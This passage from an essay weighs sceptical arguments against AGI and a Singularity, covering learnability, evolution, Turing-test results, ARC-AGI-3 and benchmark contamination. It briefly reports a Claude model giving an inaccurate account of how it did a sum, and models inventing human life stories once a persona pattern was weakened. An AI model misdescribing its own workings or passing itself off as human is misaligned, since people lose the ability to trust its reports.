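Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every possible procedure in their heads, since their working memory is small. They use pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include these written steps, learning the procedure may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the problem may become unnatural. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts each one with a new, secret, random key, so a machine that failed at this would be no less intelligent than people are. Most procedures that people follow may also be close to known ones, and the training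 data may contain computer code for them. To repair the proof, a sceptic would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. The claim that it is inevitable was one of their main targets, and they argue that anyone who claims this must have a fast procedure that is guaranteed to find AGI. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims certainty, but AGI could be likely, or merely possible, without such a guarantee.

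His reply has been public since November 2024 and appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest's June 2026 article presents the theorem as established and does not discuss his objection.

### Behaving like people and being as capable as people

Even a repaired theorem would be about imitation, because Ingenia succeeds only if the machine does what people would do. A chess program would score worse for finding brilliant moves that no person would think of, and a calculator would score worse for never forgetting to carry a one. The theorem therefore does not cover machines that match or exceed human abilities by behaving differently from people.

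Such machines need not learn from human examples. AlphaZero learned from its own wins and losses. This sort of training would suit an engineer who wanted a machine to design better chips, but AI-by-Learning does not include a score of that kind.

A sceptic might reply that a true AGI could imitate people if asked, so if no feasible process can produce an imitator, none can produce AGI. This is a fair point about AGI, at least if "imitate" means more than beating chance. But it does not apply to a machine that is excellent at engineering and very bad at passing for a person, and such a machine might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

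Human intelligence is also a problem for the claim that no feasible process can produce it. Guerzhoy (2026) considers people who believe that the mind is physical and that no physical process could produce human-level language without solving an intractable problem. They have to accept either that P = NP or that language arose on Earth through an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds the first easier to believe. People who think the problem was never intractable can reject both, but a sceptic who insists that it is will probably prefer the accident, and then has to explain how natural selection produced something so unlikely.

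## Does the evolution of intelligence show that it cannot be engineered?

Natural selection is the most obvious counterexample to the premise that intelligence can't be produced without a blueprint. Some sceptics reply that no engineer could match the time and luck evolution needed. Others think evolution gave living things a kind of agency that no program can have. Believers in AGI argue that if a blind process could produce intelligence, designers who can plan ahead should be able to do so too.

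### From "it happened" to "we can do it"

The roboticist Hans Moravec was already arguing for the optimistic reading in 1976. He compared AI with flight, which animals had shown to be possible long before people could do it. Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
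2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The first premise is enough to show that human-level intelligence breaks no law of logic or physics. The second is a much bigger claim. Gravity produced Jupiter mechanically, but nobody expects engineers to make a planet soon. They know roughly how planets form but don't have the material. Something that has happened in nature can therefore still be impossible in practice for people, so the argument depends on how many resources evolution needed to produce intelligence.

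Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of supporting the second premise. The first is that if evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it somehow. They point out that this takes optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. Someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need to mention evolution at all. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, by copying programs with random changes and keeping the best ones, if they had enough computing power. Both ways also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

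### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power from the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24, which they raise to 10^25 to cover all other animals. A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. To fit a billion years of nervous systems into one year, a computer would have to run all these models a billion times faster than life:

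10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second.

With cruder or more detailed models of a neuron, they get a range from 10^31 to 10^44, though the crudest models they describe would lower the figure only to about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of growth at that rate would only just reach 10^31, the bottom of the range.

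In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also estimated the total number of operations. She assumed that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds and that all their nervous systems together did the equivalent of 10^25 operations a second. This gives 10^41 operations, a figure known as the evolution anchor. Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's range by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives about 10^38 to 10^51 operations, which includes Cotra's figure.

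By comparison, training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, among the largest published figures for an AI system. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times as large. AI chips of that period did roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would need about 10^29 joules, more than 100 million years of the world's present energy use. A faithful rerun of evolution is therefore impossible in practice with anything like present hardware.

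An engineer trying to evolve intelligence on a computer would have no reason to repeat natural evolution exactly. Much of natural evolution went into things a computer doesn't need, such as the chemistry that powers cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also kept repeating mutations that had always been fatal. It didn't consistently select for intelligence either, because a clever brain uses a lot of energy and matures slowly, and an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. An engineer can select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder.

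An engineer can also search in ways that evolution can't. Suppose a neural network has a billion parameters. Someone who changed one parameter at a time and checked the score after each change would need a billion trials to find out which way every parameter should move. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, finds this out for all the parameters with about as much computation as a few trials. It only works if small changes in the parameters make small changes in the score.

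Nobody knows how much of the gap such methods could close. Shulman and Bostrom say they might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A sceptic could add that both estimates count only the animals' brains. If intelligence can evolve only in a world as detailed as the real one, someone would have to simulate that world too, which would be hopeless at the level of individual particles. Shulman and Bostrom think it more likely that a simpler artificial world, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but they haven't demonstrated it. The estimates therefore rule out one way of producing intelligence and leave open how much computation the others would need.

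### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The assumption about luck is harder to check than it looks. Suppose the universe has 10^22 planets where life could start. Observers would then exist on 10^21 planets if intelligence arises on one in ten, and on 10^10 if it arises on one in a trillion.

Human existence alone can't show that intelligence evolves easily, because of an observation selection effect. Whichever hypothesis is true, all observers live on a planet where intelligence arose, so finding it on their own planet doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses. Similarly, nobody can work out the odds of a lottery by asking the winners whether they won. By contrast, an astronomer who picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have strong evidence for the first hypothesis, because that discovery is 10^11 times more likely if the hypothesis is true.

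Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is complete. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate room. The people know the set-up but not how the coin landed. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, and should think heads and tails equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

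If the self-indication assumption is right, observers in the planet example should think the first hypothesis 10^11 times as likely as the second, and the worry about luck almost disappears. But Shulman and Bostrom show that this assumption can outweigh nearly any evidence. In their example, even if all the biological evidence favoured, by a trillion trillion to one, the hypothesis that intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis was false. They should also be certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, provided they initially gave this a probability above zero. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but an argument for AGI that depends on accepting them won't persuade many sceptics.

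### Crows and octopuses

Without the self-indication assumption, the evidence has to come from things that observers could exist without, such as echolocation. Suppose echolocation evolves either on every planet like Earth or on one in a hundred. People would exist either way, so the fact that bats have it favours the first possibility by a hundred to one.

Clever animals outside the human line of descent are evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago, and both groups also use tools. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight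 wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a worm's nervous system to brains like these cannot be extraordinarily improbable, because evolution has done it several times.

Extraordinary luck could still have played a part before or after that stretch of evolution. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same distant ancestors, and something about those systems may have been a rare stroke of luck. Similarly, eyes have evolved in many groups of animals, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Luck may also have played a part later, since no other living species has gone from abilities like a crow's to abilities like a human's. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get that far may prevent any other from following.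 People have driven many species to extinction, and now occupy the place in nature that a second tool-making species would need.

A crow's brain might also be a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that can't easily be applied to other tasks.

### Hard steps

Sceptics can also appeal to how late humans evolved. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had taken about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter therefore thought it most likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would then appear on very few planets, and on those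 it would have to appear before the star burned out.

In this model, the path to intelligence includes one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die. This is likely in hundreds of throws, but a dozen throws give only about a one in four chance.

The model also predicts when success should come. If there is one hard step, the rare successes are spread evenly over the available time, so on average they come halfway through. If there are n hard steps, the chance of finishing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. With five steps, only one success in 32 comes in the first half of the period, since (1/2)^5 = 1/32. The average time of success, as a fraction of the period, is

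n/(n + 1).

Carter at first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years. People appeared after nearly 5 billion, which suggests one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate studies suggested that the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about another billion years. On that estimate, people appeared about five sixths of the way through the habitable period, which fits five hard steps, though Carter thinks anything from about four to eight is reasonable.

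The model also limits how much this helps sceptics. If there had been a hundred hard steps, only about one success in 80 million would have come with a sixth of the time still left, so intelligence can't have needed a long series of them. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated. But the model doesn't limit how hard any one step was. In successful cases even a nearly impossible step has to happen within the time available, so its date doesn't reveal its difficulty.

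Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They think people arrived late because Earth could not have supported them earlier, which would be an ordinary cause of delay that Carter overlooked. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least half as much oxygen as the air contains today. The air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed.

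Defenders of hard steps also point out that the main candidates seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that a second case might have died out without leaving a trace, or that the first might have prevented others. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the parts that carry out photosynthesis, in the ancestors of plants and algae. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar, at most 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know that they had existed.

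Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. In 2007, Carter suggested that the rise of oxygen was itself a result of hard steps, because living things produced it. Mills and colleagues reply that the rise may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but they admit that nobody knows whether it was.

This dispute matters less to engineers than to astronomers looking for aliens. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and humans. Engineers who work with silicon can skip the first four. Even if each of those was very unlikely, that would explain why we see no signs of aliens without showing that machines can't think. Only the last step, and perhaps the origin of nervous systems, might involve something that engineers would have to discover for themselves.

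### Old skills and new ones

Another sceptical argument is based on how long ago different human abilities evolved. In 1988 Moravec remarked that it is comparatively easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been improving the senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought evolved recently and seems difficult to people only because they are not yet very good at it.

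Brooks used the same history to argue about how to build robots. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and insects about 450 million, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that sensing and moving must be the hard part, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can do the rest. A sceptic can go further and say that human reasoning depends on those old skills throughout. An engineer who looks at a bracket and sees that it will bend is using a sense of weight and force that she got from handling things. If so, a machine without those skills could only do a hollow imitation of her job.

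However, if abstract thought is the recent and simple part of intelligence, it should be the easiest part to engineer, and designing machines mostly requires abstract thought. Chess computers beat the world champion even though they could not move the pieces themselves. An AI that designs machines could likewise leave construction to people, and calculate whether a bracket will bend instead of sensing it. The sceptic would have to show that some necessary knowledge can come only from having a body. Moravec did not regard his paradox as an obstacle to AGI, and expected robots to match people within decades.

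### Goals of their own

Some biologists think evolution gave organisms an ability no program can have. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an agent meets in its surroundings. For example, a coin is for paying, but someone without a screwdriver can turn a screw with it. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, that algorithms therefore can't discover new ones, and that no ordinary computer can have true general intelligence.

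Finding a new use often means looking at a problem in a new way. One of their examples is a number puzzle that is very awkward to solve by algebra but easy for anyone who thinks of counting the closed loops in the printed digits (two in an 8, one in a 6).

It is plausible that nobody can list every use of a coin, but that doesn't mean a program can't find new ones. Nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a program with a vocabulary and a few grammar rules can produce sentences its author never thought of. Roli and colleagues could answer that grammar determines in advance what counts as a sentence, but nothing does the same for uses. But people can put any use they discover into words, and a program can produce any string of words. The difficult part is picking out the few useful suggestions from the useless ones.

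Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully work out which features of the world matter. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. An organism lives in a "large world" with countless features, and must first work out which are relevant. That depends on what the organism wants, and its most basic want is to stay alive, because it has to keep building and repairing itself. For the same reason, Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that programs can't be true agents. They don't build themselves, so they have no goals except those that people give them.

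The goal may not have to be the machine's own. Engineers at a pump company can tell which facts matter for designing a better pump, even if the company chose the goal and they don't care about pumps. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the engineers can do this only because they are living things with wants. But on their account bacteria also have wants, and bacteria can't design pumps. Engineers must therefore have something else that explains the difference, and a sceptic would need to show that no machine could have it without being alive.

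Roli and colleagues accept that engineers may still build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". They deny that these systems would have true general intelligence, but an intelligence explosion requires only abilities. Their argument is also limited to algorithms, so it does not rule out an artificial thing that builds and maintains itself as organisms do.

### A mind that is not a mechanism

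The American mathematician William Dembski rejects the first premise of Chalmers's argument. He is a leading defender of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* (Dembski, 2024), he argues that the human mind is not a mechanical device and that AGI will never exist.

Several of his reasons concern differences between people and present machines. A child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, while language models train on hundreds of billions or more. A newt can regrow a leg, and no machine can do anything similar. These differences are real, but a machine that needs more data to learn and can't repair itself might still be good at engineering. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, so what the child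 can do at ten doesn't come from the billion words alone.

Dembski's most distinctive reason is what he calls the oracle problem. In computer science, an oracle is an outside source that supplies an algorithm with answers. He argues that language models need people as oracles, and cites experiments in which models trained on the output of other models got worse because rarer kinds of material disappeared. He also claims that a neural network can't produce anything fundamentally new, because all its outputs lie in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions.

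The experiments are a good reason not to train a model only on its own writing. But a machine can also learn from measurements, or from whether its designs work, and a person doesn't have to supply either kind of information. The claim about dimensions would also rule out new novels. The alphabet fixes a finite set of possible books of up to a million characters, yet novelists still write new ones.

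Dembski is better known for another argument, the conservation of information, which he developed with the engineer Robert Marks. It is related to the no-free-lunch theorems and holds that a search that does better than chance must already contain information about its target, and that finding such a search is at least as hard as finding the target directly. Dembski uses it against the theory that unguided evolution produced complex living things. Even if he were right about evolution, the argument would be a strange objection to AGI, because engineers do supply their searches with information when they choose the data, how results are scored and the form of the network.

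If people need oracles too, Dembski has to explain where theirs come from. He suggests that a person may be like a radio, which plays a symphony without composing it, and that quantum physics leaves room for information to enter the world from "transcendent sources". Anyone who believes this can consistently reject Chalmers's argument, since evolution would then not have produced human intelligence mechanically. His main evidence, though, is how inspiration feels to people who have it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the key to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he had not been thinking about mathematics. But he had worked on the subject every day for two weeks shortly before, so his brain could have kept working on it without his noticing.

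## What do the machines built so far show about the claim?

A machine that does what somebody said no machine could do refutes that prediction, but a failure proves much less because a later machine may succeed. The record so far therefore can't show that a Singularity is impossible, but it can show how well the arguments for impossibility have predicted events. Landgrebe and Smith are good sceptics to check because they made definite predictions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

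### Dialogue and crows

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that an AGI would have to master human dialogue "in its full generality", that no machine could do this, and that AGI was therefore impossible. They gave three reasons why no machine could. Dialogue doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Speakers also leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine couldn't learn it from their words. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to manage dialogue only in "highly restricted contexts".

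Landgrebe and Smith expected too little of machine learning, which they said could not be extended to human dialogue. They had asked for a machine that could talk about an open-ended variety of topics without requiring special effort from its user. Engineers have since used machine learning to build chatbots that millions of people talk to in roughly this way. It is harder to judge whether these chatbots have "full generality", because any machine, like any person, will handle some conversations badly.

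Three years later they made the bolder claim that nobody could engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). Smith added that the convincing outputs of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had come to look like "clever parlor tricks". He also said that machine learning can't discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, which the human brain does every day.

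Nobody has tested a machine against a crow, and the result would depend on the tasks. The prediction still stands if rivalling a crow means living as a wild one does, because no robot can find its own food and raise young among cats and cars. If it means solving problems, machines can already do some things that crows can't, such as writing software. Smith's remark about discovering rules is easier to check, because researchers have since built a test of something close to it.

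### Turing's game with real players

Turing's own version of his test compares machines with people in conversation on any topic, with a judge trying to identify the machine, though Landgrebe and Smith said in 2019 that it was not a useful criterion for AGI. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results in which machines passed the three-player version. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer experiment.

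In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. In the five-minute version, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games. Some language models received only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the person.

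| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine passes if interrogators identify the human no more often than they would by guessing, which is 50% of the time. Across both five-minute groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The 15-minute games address the complaint that five minutes is too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

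Passing this test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human. The models also needed people to write the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. This reliance on people is a clear case of what Roitblat calls anthropogenic debt.

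Other versions of the game have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested speech, human judges were still right about 73% of the time. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tried a harder version in *Who are you?* (2026), in which a language model imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues had to say which player was the real person. They picked the machine over a human impersonator in 7 rounds out of 10, but picked the real researcher over the machine in 13 out of 20. Guessing could easily have produced either result, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine can fool someone's friends.

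Fifteen minutes of typed chat is far from the full generality of dialogue, as Landgrebe and Smith could object, but conversation with a suspicious stranger on any subject is not a highly restricted context either. Their argument made dialogue a *necessary* condition for AGI, so a machine that meets the condition is not necessarily an AGI, but it does remove a reason for saying that AGI is impossible.

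### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 bears on Smith's remark about rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026. It puts a machine into a simple on-screen game without giving it instructions or telling it the goal. The machine has to try moves to learn what they do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

Scores depend on how many actions a machine takes compared with a good first-time human player. On each level the score is

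(human actions ÷ machine actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the testers planned to stop a machine once it had used five times the human number. A machine that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%. At the launch the best model scored 0.37%, which suggests that it left most levels unfinished.

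In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered how a model that could work on unsolved mathematics could fail at games that he and his readers could beat. He also pointed out that if the trend continued, machines would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

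Astra also has a better-known score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The standard harness, which produced the 62.7% score, lets a model keep notes of its choice. The other also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the record gets too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 62.7% is the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and it is still about eight times as high.

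Whether the second harness is a trick depends on what it adds. At the launch, an earlier Claude model with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The knowledge there came from people. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems reasonable, since human players can remember theirs.

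The newest results support the same conclusion. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special set-up. In the foundation's separate competition, the winning team scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open-source program that runs offline.

These games are not an open environment in Smith's sense, because each has fixed rules and a small screen, so nobody has refuted his remark as he worded it. But the machine has to discover the rules. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down how unfamiliar games worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it went. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained machines do well only where somebody has already told them the rules.

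### The sceptics' case against the scores

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores mostly show how good developers have become at raising scores. The first of their two main complaints is contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Language models are trained on so much of the internet that developers can rarely rule this out. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could supply it. It is hard to see how they could have done this without having been trained on the questions.

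Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its changes pass the project's own tests. The best systems were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

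Of these two faults, remembered answers inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. If a model could pass the 82 flawed problems only by luck or memory, one that had not memorized the answers could not score much above 84%. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code they had not seen, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith fairly add that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

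The second complaint is that companies tune their models to the test, an instance of Goodhart's law. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, the luckiest would have looked better than it was.

Tuning may also have helped on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the Witness games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having practised on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but they don't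 show that it had seen the actual games.

Landgrebe and Smith also rely on *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, or 31 with 5 discs and 1,023 with 10. Beyond a certain number of discs every model failed completely, even when the researchers told it the method.

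Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that a full list of moves for a large stack was longer than the models could write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, they produced one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers had counted every answer to them as wrong.

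Lawsen's reply deals well with the long puzzles but less well with the short ones. One model made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within five moves on a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of the river puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models of early 2025 did depend on having examples of a problem in their training data, much as Landgrebe and Smith say.

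They write that it would be "a mistake" to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates their thesis, because a faulty test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. They also grant that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though the gains are smaller.

### Problems with no answer to remember

Contamination can't explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved, because the training data contained no answer to copy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by links, if no single link holds two parts of the network together, one can choose a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. This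 is a company's report about its own product, but it comes with a proof, which mathematicians can check without trusting whoever wrote it.

Success on hidden tests is weaker but still useful evidence. OpenAI says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of the problems are unpublished, but OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so outsiders can't rule out that this access raised the score. ARC Prize also keeps the games for its official scores unpublished. Practice on similar games could raise a machine's score, as it would a person's, but the machine would still have to work out the rules of each new game.

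Landgrebe and Smith now predict that machines will fail tests of this kind if testers keep renewing the problems and hold them back from training, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Taken literally, this is already false. Almost any paragraph that a user types is a sequence nobody has written before, and chatbots routinely answer such paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, but they would need to say which ones before anyone could test the prediction. Otherwise a sceptic can dismiss any success afterwards by saying that the case wasn't really new.

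One important weakness of current machines is that they are unreliable on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. In 2025 it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, mostly in software, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. That model is now old, but a gap of this kind appears whenever mistakes accumulate. If a model has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute and succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks, it will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than one minute. Landgrebe and Smith blame machine-written code for costly maintenance and outages, but add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

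### Trained without a theory

Nobody who built these systems had a theory of conversation or of how to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. After training, researchers had to study the systems much as biologists study an organism.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the answer's approximate size, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model, like Polanyi's cyclist, had a skill that it could not correctly describe.

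In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues published a finding relevant to the persona in the Turing test. In three language models, they found a pattern of activity that tracks how far a model is behaving as a helpful assistant rather than as some other character. When they weakened the pattern, the models took on other characters more readily and sometimes invented human life stories. Researchers can now find and adjust one influence on which character a model adopts, but they still can't explain how the network composes a convincing life story.

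Engineers have built machines that can hold a good conversation, although nobody has defined one. This is evidence against the idea that people can't create what they can't define, but it doesn't refute the weaker principle that builders need some way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Engineers trained these machines using a score at every step, and progress has been easiest to demonstrate where success is easy to check, such as in games, software and mathematics.

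### Whether to call it intelligence

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the machines are intelligent. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings, but few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Fluent text is no longer scarce or a reliable sign of a mind behind it. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that language models only produce likely-looking text and that readers supply the meaning.

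The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that machines with general intelligence already exist. They say that people credit one another with general intelligence based on what they can do, without requiring perfection or expertise in everything, and they think present language models meet the same standard. ARC Prize is more cautious. Although Astra had just come close to the maximum score on ARC Prize's test, co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reports.

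Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". Bender and Hanna object to what people infer from the machines' output, so they could accept every score and proof without changing their minds. Even if they are right, that would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Landgrebe and Smith disagree with Chen about how machines will perform in situations unlike their training, which experiments could settle.

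If sceptics say that nobody can define intelligence but are confident that a machine which talks, learns unfamiliar games and proves theorems is not intelligent, they must have some way of recognising intelligence, or at least its absence. Engineers can judge their next attempt in the same way.

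## Would a machine face the same obstacle in improving itself?

For a Singularity to happen, a machine as intelligent as people would have to produce a better one, which would have to produce one better still. A sceptic can therefore apply the blueprint premise a second time, arguing that a trained network has no theory of intelligence either, so even if engineers stumbled on a machine as intelligent as themselves, it could not produce a better one.

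Good expected no such obstacle. He thought that once people had built the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

### Good's argument step by step

Good gave his argument in a few lines. With the reasoning that Chalmers supplies, it runs roughly like this:

1. People build a machine, M1, that is better than they are at designing machines.
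2. So M1 can design a better machine than any that people can design.
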